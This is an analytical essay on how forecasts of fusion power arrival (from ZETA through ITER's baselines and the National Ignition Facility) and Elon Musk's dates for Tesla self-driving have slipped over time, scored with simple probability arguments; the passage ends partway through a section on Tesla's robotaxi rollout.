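Harwell withdrew its claim about ZETA in less than four months. The neutrons came from instabilities in the plasma, as recounted in *Sixty years ago* from ITER, the international organisation building a very large tokamak in France. Anyone who had forecast an earlier arrival of fusion power because of ZETA should then have reversed that change.

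At the second Geneva conference that September, Cockcroft agreed with Peter Thonemann, the leader of the ZETA team, that reaching break-even might well take ten years. He expected at least ten more to pass before anyone knew whether an economic power station was practicable. His forecast had slipped since January, when he guessed that fusion power itself would take twenty-odd years.

Edward Teller, the American physicist known for his work on the hydrogen bomb, was more pessimistic at the same conference and turned out to be right. He thought controlled fusion was possible but did not expect it to be "a thing of practical importance" before the end of the century.

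Eduard Hintz, a German physicist, later told the IAEA that fusion scientists said "20 years or more" because journalists would not accept "we don't know" as an answer, and nobody could predict what would happen over so long a time. Hintz was recalling his youth some fifty years later and may have simplified the story. But if he was right, "twenty years" often meant only that the speaker could not predict that far ahead, so there was no reason to reduce the number as the years passed.

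### From 1968 to the optimist's timetable

In February 1968 *Science News* reported a forecast by David Rose, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rose thought full-scale development could begin within five years and fusion might need another 20 to 30 years to reach the grid. Temming reprints the passage in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*, under the heading "Power within 30 years". Rose's figures add up to as much as 35 years, or 2003 at the latest. That date depends on development starting within five years, so his critics need to show that it did before they count the whole delay against him.

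In 1971, Richard Post, a physicist at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California, published a chart that had commercial fusion widely available by 1990. He called it "An Optimist's Fusion Power Timetable", according to OODA Loop's *Fusion, forever the energy of tomorrow*. Judging by the title, 1990 was a date for fusion if development went well, and Post may have thought a later one more likely. A Caltech article that appears to be from the 1970s quotes a physicist named Gould who, even at his most optimistic, did not expect fusion to contribute much to the power supply before 2000.

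| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Date given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Bhabha | A method of controlled release | By 1975 | Arguable |
| January 1958 | Cockcroft | Practical power | 1968 to 2008, probably after 1978 | Missed |
| September 1958 | Thonemann | Knowing whether fusion can generate electricity | About 1968 | Missed |
| September 1958 | Teller | Practical importance | Not before 2000 | Correct |
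| 1968 | Rose | Power on the grid | By 1993 to 2003 | Missed |
| 1971 | Post | Widespread commercial power | 1990, for an optimist | Missed |

Of the forecasts here, only Cockcroft's has a range wide enough to test as a rough probability. If he meant that fusion power had no chance of arriving in the first ten years, an even chance of arriving by year 20, and a constant hazard after year 10, the chance of fifty years without it was about 6%. If "twenty plus" meant an even chance by year 25, the chance was 16%. Either he was unlucky or his range was too narrow, but the forecast was hardly absurd.

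### The joke in print

The joke that fusion is thirty years away, and always will be, appeared a generation after the first forecasts. In *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be*, Popik traces the earliest known printing of that exact wording to *Business Week* in 1990, and its pattern to an older joke about Brazil as the country of the future. The magazine quoted Robert Park, a University of Maryland physicist, who repeated the line and added, "Except now, it seems to be 60 years away."

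A similar, slightly older remark comes from a 1986 panel discussion at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, where a speaker said that commercial fusion always seems to be 25 or 30 years away. Earlier versions may well have circulated by word of mouth.

The number of years in the joke varies. In November 2014, Brooks used twenty in *Forever 20 years away*, and the BBC used thirty. A scientific article from the same year has forty. Popik also found a 2006 internet comment saying that fusion had been forty years away thirty years earlier and was now only 25 years away. In that version, the time remaining falls by half a year for every year that passes, which is close to what researchers later found when they collected published forecasts.

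### Forty-five sources and two straight lines

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy*, tested the joke that fusion power is always the same number of years away. They searched three databases of academic literature for work on fusion that contained phrases such as "years away", then followed its references to further sources. They accepted reports, editorials and magazine articles as well as research papers. After reading the full texts, they kept 45 sources from 1985 to 2022 and took 49 estimates of the time remaining from them, 23 for a demonstration plant and 26 for a commercial one. Where a source gave a range, they used the midpoint.

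They then fitted a straight line to each set, plotting the years remaining against the year of publication. The slope is −0.25 for a demonstration plant and −0.43 for a commercial plant. One sentence of the article swaps the two slopes, but the next sentence and the results table give them correctly, and the listed figures confirm the table.

Takeda and colleagues describe the falling lines as progress because the expected wait for a demonstration plant shortened by 2.5 years per decade. If the expected date had stayed fixed, the wait would have shortened by 10 years per decade. Instead, the date moved back by about 7.5 years per decade. On the fitted line, a forecast made in 1989 puts the plant in 2018, and one made in 2022 puts it in 2043.

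Neither slope differs reliably from zero. If the years remaining had no trend, chance alone would produce slopes at least this far from zero 21% of the time for the demonstration plant and 17% for the commercial one. The straight-line fits therefore can't rule out the joke that fusion is always the same number of years away, which implies a slope of zero. The evidence is stronger against a fixed arrival date, which implies a slope of −1. The standard error, a measure of how far chance might have moved the slope, is about 0.19 for the demonstration plant, so its slope is nearly four standard errors from −1. For the commercial plant, the standard error is about 0.30, and the slope is just under two standard errors from −1.

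Even the stronger result depends heavily on one source. The only one of the 23 demonstration figures from before 2000 comes from a 1989 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report, which says "Fusion energy was 10 or 20 years away". The past tense suggests that the writer may have been describing an earlier view. Without that figure, the slope becomes −0.57, with a standard error of 0.22. The downward trend is then statistically significant, and the evidence against a fixed date is borderline.

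### The date that stopped moving

Takeda and colleagues put more trust in curves, which fit the figures better than straight lines. On these curves, the predicted wait for a demonstration plant rose to a peak of 29.2 years in 2006, and the wait for a commercial plant rose to a peak of 53 years in 2001. Both then fell. They summarise the demonstration curve in four numbers at ten-year intervals, which match the curve's values in the years below.

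| Year of forecast | Fitted years remaining | Implied date | Slip over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 | |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 | 19 years |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 | 10 years |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 | None |

The article counts back from 2023, the year it appeared, which would make the dates 2012, 2031, 2041 and 2041. The pattern is the same either way. In the 1990s the implied date moved later by almost two years per year, almost twice as fast as in the joke. It did not change between 2012 and 2022.

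That is a real change from the earlier record, and the joke doesn't describe it. The cause is less clear. A decade without a plant should push a coherent forecaster's median later unless good news offsets it. Takeda and colleagues suggest possible causes, including milestones in the public laser and tokamak programmes and the arrival of private companies, but they accept that their data can't show whether the companies sped up progress or benefited from the optimism.

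The forecast date could also have stopped moving because different people were making the forecasts. Twelve of the 23 demonstration figures are from 2019 to 2022, and five of those give 2040. Several repeat official targets, such as a British plan for a plant by 2040 and an American proposal for a pilot plant by the same year. Official targets tend not to change until someone replans the project. It is too early to judge the 2040 forecasts, and the figures end in 2022, the year of the first laser ignition, so they reflect almost no reaction to it.

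The demonstration curve is a parabola, so once the years remaining start to fall, they fall faster every year. The implied date is latest, at about 2041, for forecasts made in 2017 and then moves earlier. If the curve continued, the years remaining would reach zero in 2031, nine years before the date the same curve implies for forecasts made in 2022. The 1992 value rests almost entirely on that single report from 1989, so the large slip of the 1990s is much less certain than it looks in the table.

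### Jokes counted as forecasts

The search terms included "years away" and "always years", which made the search more likely to pick up the joke that fusion is always some number of years away. Eleven of the 26 commercial figures come from versions of that joke. Takeda and colleagues recorded a forecast of fifty years from *An Indispensable Truth*, a 2011 book by the physicist Francis Chen, which the publisher described as dispelling the notion that fusion is always fifty years away. Another figure comes from a 2018 book chapter, co-written by Takeda, that mentioned the thirty-year version of the joke.

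They defend this by arguing that a writer can choose which number to repeat, so the choice reflects the writer's own view. That may be true of some writers, but it can't be true of someone who quotes the joke to reject it.

The number in these jokes has its own trend, which distorts the slope as well as adding noise. In the table it is fifty in every case from 1996 to 2011, forty in 2014 and 2015, and thirty from 2018 to 2020. Part of the apparent fall in the wait for commercial fusion therefore reflects a change in how people told the joke, or in which versions the search found. Popik's examples include thirty-year versions from 1990, 2006, 2010, 2014 and 2015. Without the eleven jokes, the commercial slope becomes −0.60, but with only 15 figures its standard error rises to 0.48, so the data are consistent with both a slope of zero and a slope of −1.

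Other entries also depended on the judgement of Takeda and colleagues. A 2005 book by Garry McCracken and Peter Stott stated that a fusion power plant could be putting electricity into the grid within 30 years. The 2012 edition has the same words, and the researchers counted both. This moved the implied date from 2035 to 2042 without any sign that McCracken and Stott had reconsidered it.

They also had to assign many milestones by hand. A 2020 article gave 2035 as the earliest date for a burning plasma, one that fusion itself keeps hot. This would be a physics result that supplies no power to the grid, but they recorded it as a demonstration plant 15 years away. They also classified a 2021 article about companies that hoped to sell reactors in the 2030s as a demonstration forecast. They entered statements such as "at least 25 years" as 25, which treats the earliest possible date as a best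 guess and makes the whole collection look more optimistic than its sources.

Some people expect fusion power never to arrive, and their forecasts can't be expressed as a number of years remaining. Using evidence up to 2009, Dittmar (2018) concluded in *The Future of Nuclear Energy* that commercial fusion power "will never become a reality". An average of forecast dates leaves out such a forecast, but a median can include it by treating it as later than all the dates.

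The 45 sources are almost all by different people. The results are useful as a history of opinion, but they can't show whether any individual was too slow to change a forecast date after a miss.

### The opposite reading

Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from much of the same material. They plotted the forecast arrival date against the year of the forecast for predictions made from 1986 to 2025, with data from Takeda and colleagues and two other publications. A diagonal line on this plot marks where the two dates are equal. No forecast can lie below it, and the trend of the forecasts should meet it when fusion arrives. Rafelski and Steinmetz fitted straight lines to the forecasts and inferred that a conventional magnetic fusion reactor would not become available in the foreseeable future.

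The two plots contain the same information. The forecast date is the year of publication plus the years remaining, so a slope of −0.25 in years remaining is a slope of +0.75 in forecast date. Takeda and colleagues see a shrinking wait where Rafelski and Steinmetz see a receding date, and both descriptions are correct.

If extended, Takeda and colleagues' straight lines would reach the diagonal in about 2105 for a demonstration plant and 2100 for a commercial one, which would put the commercial plant first. Their parabola, fitted to the same 23 demonstration figures, reaches it in 2031, more than seventy years earlier than the demonstration line. Because the result depends so much on the choice of line or curve, neither date deserves any weight as a forecast.

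Rafelski and Steinmetz also have a position to defend, since they think magnetic confinement is the wrong approach and prefer smaller laser-driven and particle-beam schemes. Rafelski is named on patents for fusion concepts. The forecasts they plotted cover fusion projects in general, so a pessimistic trend would count against their preferred schemes too. Yet they write that they would be surprised if no reactor unrelated to ITER were running before 2039. The recent forecasts in the plot imply a similar date, though Rafelski and Steinmetz expect other machines to meet it.

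### Waits as long as the programme

In *Fusion power's future*, a letter to *Physics Today*, Turchi (2022) recalls sixty years of briefings and promises and proposes a different rule from the joke's. When the research programmes were ten years old, he writes, the reactor was ten years away, and when they were thirty years old, it was thirty years away. He calls this a problem in which "the only time scale is the elapsed time".

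A forecaster who doesn't know the hazard rate and goes only by the time elapsed will expect a longer wait as more time passes. Turchi's pattern could therefore be a sensible response to ignorance, even if the people giving the briefings claimed to know more.

Only some of the dated forecasts fit the rule that the predicted wait roughly matches the programme's age. If the programme began in 1951, when the first American magnetic machine was built, it was 20 years old when Post forecast 19 more years, and 50 when forecasts for a commercial plant peaked at 53 years. But it was seven when Cockcroft said twenty-plus years, and 17 when Rose gave a range of 25 to 35. By 2022 it was 71, and the commercial forecasts that Takeda and colleagues found for that year had midpoints of 18 and 28 years. Turchi's latest figure, "more than 50 years", also falls short of the programme's age. He relied on memory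 and gave no dates for the briefings, so hindsight may partly explain the rounder figures in the pattern.

Turchi, of Compact Fusion Systems, doesn't think the pattern means that fusion will never work. Engineers used to make the same joke about electric rocket propulsion, also with a figure of thirty years, and hundreds of spacecraft now use the technology. He credits the change partly to quick, frequent rounds of building and testing, which let engineers measure progress by something other than elapsed time. He thinks useful fusion experiments may be too large and expensive for that approach unless the start-ups can make them much smaller and cheaper.

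## Schedules of public fusion programmes

Governments have paid for fusion research for most of its history, so their agencies have had to tell politicians what a given sum would buy and when. The most explicit answer is the *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) from the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which ran the American programme for a few years before the Department of Energy took over. ERDA's planners described five spending policies and projected the result of each, rather than giving a single date for a demonstration plant.

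| Path | Spending policy | Demonstration plant | Cost from 1978 until the plant starts (1978 dollars) | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Level research | Perhaps never | No total | |
| II | Moderate growth | 2005 | $16.2 billion | $580 million |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion | $740 million |
| IV | Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion | $920 million |
| V | Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion | $1,550 million |

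From path II to path IV, higher annual spending slightly lowers the total cost, because the programme pays the laboratories' running costs for fewer years.

The dates depended on experimental results as well as funding. On path III, optimistic results would have brought the plant forward to 1995, and pessimistic results would have pushed it back to 2005. If the results were poor, the planners intended to reassess in 1982 and gave no date for the plant. They didn't say how likely any of these cases was.

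The 1998 date that some people quote as the government's forecast comes from a faster path that the government rejected. According to Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, the administration chose a slower pace, and Congress heard in 1976 that a demonstration plant could not be ready before 2005 to 2010.

Congress did not sustain even the slower pace. Rowberg's table of appropriations, converted to 1978 dollars, shows that it provided about $4.5 billion from 1978 to 1998. That is 29% of the cost of path III and 41% of what path II required by 1998. Spending was slightly above path II in 1978 and 1979, fell below it in 1980 and never caught up. In 1998, when the path III plant was due to start, the programme received $99 million, compared with $654 million in the plan. Of the five paths, path I best describes these two decades, and the planners had warned that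 on that path a practical system might never be built.

### The act of 1980

The U.S. Congress tried to use funding to bring fusion power forward. The *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* set a national goal of operating a smaller engineering device by 1990 and a demonstration plant "at the turn of the twenty-first century". It also contains a clear version of the funding defence, a formal finding that progress was "limited by the funds made available rather than technical barriers".

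The Department of Energy had argued against an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980).

The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act called for the budget to rise by 25% in each of 1982 and 1983 and to double within seven years, but it provided no money. Later Congresses had to approve the funding each year, and they approved less than the act called for. GAO's *Status Of DOE's Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983), a report by the congressional auditor, found the 1982 budget about 8% below the act's figure and the 1983 budget 24% below. In 1988 the programme received $335 million, less than half of the $788 million in the act's schedule.

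By April 1983 the department had dropped both the engineering device and the demonstration plant. It planned one reactor of intermediate size instead, after which private industry would decide whether to go further. Industry representatives told GAO that they wouldn't commit large sums until somebody had built a prototype. The "fusion by 2000" target had therefore failed about seventeen years before its deadline, because the agency responsible for it had given up less than three years after the act passed.

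The definition of the milestone had also become less clear. Under the act, a demonstration plant "need not be economically competitive" with other sources of energy, but GAO's auditors described it as a commercial-sized reactor that would show fusion to be economically viable, which is much harder to build.

### Was fusion a sum of money away?

Supporters of the programme have argued ever since that progress towards fusion depends on funding rather than the passage of time. Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, compared the 1976 budget paths with the actual budgets and concluded that the provisions of the 1980 act "were never implemented". Dean had chaired the group that wrote the 1976 plan, so he had a stake in the question. More recently, Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion centre, also blames the decades of delay on funding at a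 "sub-critical level" in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*.

The defence is logically sound, because Congress never paid for path III and the planners' claim about 1998 was never tested. The budget cuts also seem to have had little to do with the physics. *Reflections on Fusion's History* (Conn, 1999) traces every major upturn and downturn in fusion research to an outside event, and energy prices are the obvious example.

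But an untested claim could still be false, and there are reasons to doubt this one.

The planners' figures support the idea of a fixed total cost only in the middle of the range. Paths II, III and IV were each projected to cost about $15 billion, despite their different completion dates. Path V would cost a third more, and path I might never produce a plant, however long Congress funded it. Much of any research budget goes on keeping laboratories open, so a dollar buys less progress when annual funding is low. At the 2000 budget, it would have taken more than a century to provide the remaining $11 billion for path III, and it is hard to believe that this would have produced a plant.

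Some parts of the plan were late even though they received their funding. ERDA's planners expected the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton to start in mid-1981. They gave it the same construction budget on paths II and III, and total funding was above path II in the two years when the builders needed it most. The reactor produced its first plasma in December 1982, about eighteen months late. In 1983 the Department of Energy expected it to reach breakeven, a Q of 1, in 1986, but it closed in 1997 without doing so. According to Rowberg, the best Q that any large tokamak had achieved with deuterium and tritium by 2000 was about 0.6. Dean describes the large tokamaks' results as "approximating" breakeven.

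The sum was probably too small as well. The 1976 planners allowed $1.2 billion for building the demonstration plant. After inflation, that is roughly the €5 billion that ITER's managers added to its cost in a single revision in 2024, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. ITER won't generate electricity. The comparison is imperfect because sharing the work among seven members makes ITER more expensive than a national project, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a fully funded path III would have run out of money before 1998.

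A harder problem for the defence that these schedules depended on funding is that anyone who wants to know when fusion will arrive needs a funding forecast too. Suppose that in 1980 a well-informed official gave a 30% chance that Congress would pay for the whole twenty-year programme, and a 50% chance that the engineers would succeed if it did. Leaving aside success on a smaller budget, the chance of a plant by 2000 was 15%. The official could say in good faith that fusion was twenty years away if the country paid for it, while thinking it very unlikely to arrive by then.

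Expecting the money was quite possibly reasonable in 1976. The fusion budget more than quadrupled after inflation between 1974 and 1977, and Congress had several times added to what the administration requested. The same expectation was harder to justify in the 1980 act, because by then the budget had fallen in real terms for three years in a row.

In 1990 an advisory panel recommended 2025 as the date for a demonstration plant, assuming that the annual budget would rise to $620 million by 1996. The 1996 budget was $244 million. In 1995 a presidential panel forecast how much funding would be available, which the earlier planners had not done. According to a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the panel thought the Energy Department's plan reasonable and desirable but unrealistic when budgets were tight, so it designed a cheaper one at about $320 million a year. By AIP's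 count, Congress provided 23.7% less than that in the first year.

Four times in twenty years, planners tied a schedule to a budget they did not get. Laplace's rule would give a fifth such plan a one-in-six chance of getting its budget. The four cases are too closely connected for that estimate to mean much, but an outsider in 1995 had good reason to discount any fusion date that depended on a budget increase.

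### ITER's baselines

A shortage of money doesn't explain ITER's delays. Its members have kept paying for construction, and its managers don't cite a lack of funds as a reason for the latest delay.

ITER's official dates go back to 2006, when its members signed their agreement and expected a first plasma in 2016. The organisation set a formal baseline in 2010 and has replaced it twice. Its *Press Conference Summary* (2024) compares the two replacements.

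| Baseline | First operation | Years remaining | Deuterium-tritium operation | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | First plasma, 2019 | 9 | 2027 | 17 |
| 2016 | First plasma, 2025 | 9 | 2035 | 19 |
| 2024 | Research operation, 2034 | 10 | 2039 | 15 |

Including the date set in 2006, successive schedules put first operation 10, 9, 9 and 10 years away. These intervals are similar partly because of when they were measured. Managers replace a baseline only once it has failed, and each new plan for finishing a machine of this size seems to need about ten years. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that first operation will always be about ten years away, or that it has the same chance of arriving each year.

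The last row also describes a different event from the earlier rows. Under the 2016 baseline, the first plasma was to be a brief test in ordinary hydrogen at 100 kiloamperes, with several important components missing. Engineers would then have spent years finishing the machine in stages, reaching the full current of 15 megaamperes, 150 times as high, in 2033. Under the 2024 baseline, they would start with a more complete machine and go straight into 27 months of research. ITER's managers say the two baselines can't be directly compared, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline*.

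Several milestones appear in both ITER's 2016 schedule and its 2024 schedule. Full magnetic energy slipped by three years, from 2033 to 2036, and deuterium-tritium operation slipped by four, from 2035 to 2039. Fusion with deuterium alone stayed at about 2035. Headlines about a decade-long delay were right if "first operation" means first plasma. Forecasts of first plasma by 2025 were wrong, even though ITER later said that the event had "relatively minimal scientific value". But the deuterium-tritium date matters more for anyone interested in fusion power. It slipped by eight years in the six years before 2016, and by four in the eight years after.

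The date has slipped more slowly recently, by half a year for each year that passes, though two slips are too few to establish a trend. If that rate continued, deuterium-tritium operation would begin in 2054. The project's main goal, a Q of at least 10 held for 400 seconds, would come later, since the operators would have to work up to it.

ITER's managers blame the slip on the pandemic, which closed factories and held up shipping and inspections, as well as components that were harder to make than expected, defects that needed repair, and planning that was "too optimistic". Becoulet, in slides on the new baseline, adds late deliveries and problems with the regulator, and calls the earlier plans "unrealistic". These reasons justify different revisions. The pandemic was new information, so even a perfect forecaster in 2016 would have had to move the date when it came. The over-optimistic planning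 wasn't new in the same sense, because ITER had already replaced one baseline by 2016 and its planners could have allowed for repeating the mistake.

An official schedule can differ greatly from what its managers believe. ITER says it had made clear since October 2020 that a first plasma in 2025 was no longer achievable, but it did not present a replacement schedule until the summer of 2024. The official baseline therefore kept the 2025 date for more than three and a half years after the project had publicly ruled it out. An analyst who treated the baseline as a forecast would have thought that ITER was confident in 2023 and shocked in 2024.

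ITER's 2024 plan was still in force a year later. At a fusion conference in 2025, Yoon, Loarte and colleagues (2025) described it as the adopted baseline, and ITER's director-general, Barabaschi (2025), was working from it.

### The ignition campaign

The National Ignition Facility is the clearest example of what happens when a fusion programme does get its money. Its main purpose is research on the American nuclear weapons stockpile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fusion Energy*, so it drew on the defence budget and escaped the worst of the cuts to fusion energy. In 2004, while the laser was still under construction, Dean expected it to ignite a fuel pellet around 2010. The Department of Energy later organised a national campaign that aimed for ignition by the end of September 2012.

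The campaign fell far short of ignition. The laser worked, delivering up to about 1.8 megajoules to the target, but the best shots released only a few thousandths of a megajoule of fusion energy. Computer simulations had predicted ignition under roughly these conditions, so the miss showed that the main tool for forecasting the next attempt was unreliable.

Officials then became less confident. In December 2012 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that funds the laser, told Congress that it was too early to say whether the facility could reach ignition. In its next major review, published in 2016, the reviewers treated it as an open question whether the laser would ever ignite a target in its existing configuration, as well as when. The best shots had improved about tenfold since 2012 but still returned less than 2% of the laser's energy.

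In August 2021, a shot at the National Ignition Facility released about 70% as much energy as the laser delivered, but attempts to repeat it that autumn fell well short. On 5 December 2022, the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and the target released 3.15, a Q of about 1.5. The facility thus achieved ignition ten years and two months after the National Ignition Campaign's deadline.

The reviewers gave no probabilities, so nobody can score their forecasts, but a hypothetical example shows that a pessimist could have outscored an optimist. An optimist might have given a 90% chance of ignition by the 2012 deadline and, after the miss, a 90% chance by the end of 2022. A more doubtful colleague might have given 50% and then 25%. The programme missed the first date and met the second. The optimist would have given that sequence a probability of 10% × 90%, or 9%, and the colleague 50% × 25%, or 12.5%.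 The colleague scores slightly better despite the eventual success, because the optimist was so confident about the first date.

But someone who began at 50% and fell to 2% after the miss would have given the sequence a probability of only 1%, and would look much worse than the optimist. The evidence in 2012 and 2016 arguably justified a large cut in confidence, but not giving up on the laser. The reviews seem not to have gone that far, since they raised the possibility of permanent failure without predicting it and limited their doubt to the existing configuration. By 2022 the operators had better fuel capsules and a somewhat more energetic laser, so a reviewer could argue that the machine that succeeded wasn't quite the one under review. It would be an exaggeration to call that a correct forecast, but it further weakens the case that the reviews were wrong.

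The episode partly supports and partly weakens the funding defence. A well-funded programme missed its date by a decade, so money alone doesn't make fusion schedules reliable. But continued funding allowed the operators to keep shooting for that decade, and the target eventually ignited. If Congress had closed the laser in 2013, the campaign would probably now be a standard example of a fusion promise that could never have been kept.

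### Schedules as budget requests

Agencies write schedules for the people who control their money, and Rowberg's history shows how those people reacted to different dates. In 1974 officials told Congress that a demonstration reactor would come in the late 1990s, not the mid-1990s as they had said before. The responsible committee authorised more money and told them to hurry. Two years later, when the date had moved to between 2005 and 2010, the committee called the slippage "unacceptable" and added money again. But in 1984 the Department of Energy said that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years off. Rowberg thinks the prospect of paying for another four or five decades was a major reason Congress turned the programme away from energy and towards basic science. After the cuts of 1996, the department had no target date for a power plant.

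A short delay could bring a programme more money, while a long one could leave it without a purpose. Officials who understood this had a reason to keep the date about twenty years away, whatever they privately expected. That would be enough to keep the number of years remaining roughly constant, without any underlying hazard rate. Rowberg's account does not prove that anyone reasoned this way, and most of the officials may have believed their dates. The published schedule would look the same in either case.

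Schedules are better evidence of what planners think is holding them back. In the 1976 plan, raising average spending from $580 million to $920 million a year brings the plant forward by twelve years, but adding another $630 million a year gains only three more. The planners evidently believed that money was the main constraint up to a point, beyond which more of it would not speed up the experiments. They had no obvious reason to invent that limit, since it weakens the case for the largest budget. An outsider can learn more about their beliefs from this pattern than from the 1998 date, and could have learned much more if they had also recorded how likely they thought the good, middling and poor results were.

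## Dates announced by companies

The head of a company can announce a new date in an interview, whereas a government agency that wants to change a fusion schedule has to explain the change to its funders. Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, has been giving dates for self-driving cars since 2013, an unusually long series from one person.

### Musk's dates for self-driving cars

Musk gave his first date in September 2013, when he told the Financial Times that Teslas should be able to drive themselves for 90% of miles within three years. A year later he brought this forward to 2015, according to Ackerman's *Musk Promises 90% Autopilot for Teslas in 2015, Doesn't Say How*. He was more cautious about full autonomy, which in September 2014 he expected in five or six years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla will have self-driving cars in three years, Elon Musk says*.

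The table lists his main statements and omits many repeats of them. The years remaining run to the last day each statement allowed, so "this year" means 31 December.

| Date | Where he said it | Milestone | Target | Years remaining | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2013 | Financial Times | Car drives 90% of miles | Sep 2016 | 3 | Missed |
| Sep 2014 | Nikkei | Full autopilot | 2019 or 2020 | 5–6 | Missed |
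| Oct 2014 | Press interview | Car drives 90% of miles | 2015 | 1.2 | Driver assistance on highways only |
| Oct 2015 | Stanford talk | Full autonomy | Late 2018 | 3 | Missed |
| Dec 2015 | Fortune | Complete autonomy | Dec 2017 | 2 | Missed |
| Jan 2016 | Twitter | Car crosses the country to its owner | Jan 2018 | 2 | Missed |
| Jun 2016 | Code Conference | Complete autonomy | Mid-2018 | 2 | Missed |
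| Oct 2016 | Call with reporters | Los Angeles to New York, no touch of the controls | 2017 | 1.2 | Missed |
| Apr 2017 | TED talk | Driver can sleep | Spring 2019 | 2 | Missed |
| Mar 2018 | South by Southwest | Self-driving in all modes of driving | 2019 | 1.8 | Missed |
| Nov 2018 | Recode podcast | Full self-driving as a general solution | 2019 | 1.2 | Missed |
| Feb 2019 | ARK podcast | Whole trips without intervention | 2019 | 0.9 | Missed |
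| Apr 2019 | Tesla investor event | Over a million robotaxis | 2020 | 1.7 | Missed |
| Jul 2020 | Shanghai AI conference | Basic functions of level 5 | 2020 | 0.5 | Missed |
| Jan 2021 | Earnings call | More reliable than a human driver | 2021 | 0.9 | Missed |
| Apr 2022 | TED interview | Cameras and software match or exceed humans | 2022 | 0.7 | Missed |
| May 2023 | CNBC | Full autonomy | 2023 | 0.6 | Missed |
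| Oct 2024 | Cybercab unveiling | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California | 2025 | 1.2 | Missed |
| Jan 2025 | Earnings call | Paid rides in Austin, unsupervised | Jun 2025 | 0.4 | Opened on time, with a monitor in the car |
| Apr 2025 | Earnings call | Passengers can sleep, in many US cities | 2025 | 0.7 | Missed |
| Jul 2025 | Earnings call | Robotaxis for half the US population | 2025 | 0.4 | Missed |
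| Jan 2026 | Earnings call | Driverless cars in a quarter to half of the US | 2026 | 0.9 | Eight cities, with weeks left |
| Oct 2026 | Earnings call (Tesla's answer) | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars | Mid-2027 | 0.7 | Open |

Musk's date for full autonomy moved earlier before it began to slip. In September 2014 he predicted 2019 or 2020, in October 2015 he predicted late 2018, and by that December he was predicting the end of 2017, the two-year forecast he gave to Korosec (2015) in *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*. Electrek's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk drops his prediction of full autonomous driving* (2015) quoted, alongside the new date, his suggestion in an October talk that progress in AI can be measured by whether one's predictions move further out or closer in each year. By that test, progress was accelerating. Musk had some reason to choose an earlier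 date, because Tesla had just released Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, but success at level 2 turned out to be weak evidence about level 4.

After that, the forecast wait hardly changed. In the 19 statements from December 2015 to October 2026, it is never more than two years, and the median is 0.9 years. A straight line fitted to these waits has a slope of −0.12, so the forecast date moved back by almost 0.9 years per year. In June 2016, for example, Musk repeated his two-year forecast, which moved the date back. Fortune (2016) still used the earlier date and reasoned that Tesla would be only a year from its goal by the end of 2016.

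The slope is a rough measure. The milestones differ, and "this year" allows eleven months in January but only five in July.

A forecaster can coherently keep predicting the same wait, as in the joke that fusion is always thirty years away, but a short wait is much harder to defend this way than a long one. If the median wait is always thirty years, the chance of going sixty years without fusion is 25%. If a forecaster spends eleven years giving an even chance of arrival within two years, the chance of no arrival in that time is 2.2%, because eleven years contains five and a half two-year periods. With a one-year wait, the chance falls to 0.05%.

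### The year he was certain

In February 2019, Musk said on a podcast that Tesla would be "feature complete" for full self-driving that year, meaning the car would find its owner in a parking lot and drive the whole way to the destination without an intervention. He rarely said how sure he was of a forecast, but of this one he said, "I would say I am certain of that."

Musk was certain of less than the headlines suggested. Fortune (2019) took his "feature complete" claim to mean a car that could drive with nobody in it. But Musk added that people would wrongly take the phrase to mean that the system worked perfectly and needed no watching, according to CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk* (2019). Electrek's *Tesla’s Self-Driving system is coming by the end of the year* (2019) reported that the system would still need a driver's oversight. Musk expected cars to drive without a human present by 2020.

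Even the supervised version was late. Tesla gave a test version to a few customers in October 2020, ten months after the deadline, and to all North American buyers in November 2022. Drivers still had to intervene, so it is debatable whether the test version counted as feature complete.

The product-of-misses test needs probabilities, and Musk supplied only words. He was "confident" about level 5 functions in July 2020, "highly confident" about beating human reliability in January 2021 and "confident" in April 2025 that passengers would be able to sleep by the end of that year. Together with February 2019, that makes four forecasts whose periods don't overlap. Suppose "certain" means 99%, "highly confident" 90% and "confident" 80%. The chance of missing all four is then

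1% × 20% × 10% × 20% = 0.004%,

or one in 25,000. Without the disputed 2019 forecast it is one in 250. If each statement meant no more than an even chance, it is one in 16. So the record is damning if Musk's words meant what they usually mean, and merely unlucky if he was tossing a coin each time.

The choice of statements also makes Musk's record look worse. In June 2025 he said a Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer's home by the 28th of that month, and one did. In October 2024 he said Tesla would probably begin making the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, in 2026, and production began that year, though slowly. Both tasks were fairly close to completion and largely under Tesla's control. His record is much worse for milestones that required the software to handle any situation on the road.

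### From half the population to eight cities

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025, with invited riders and a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. A month later, Musk told investors that the service would probably reach about half the US population by the end of the year. In October he forecast at least 500 robotaxis in and around Austin by year-end.

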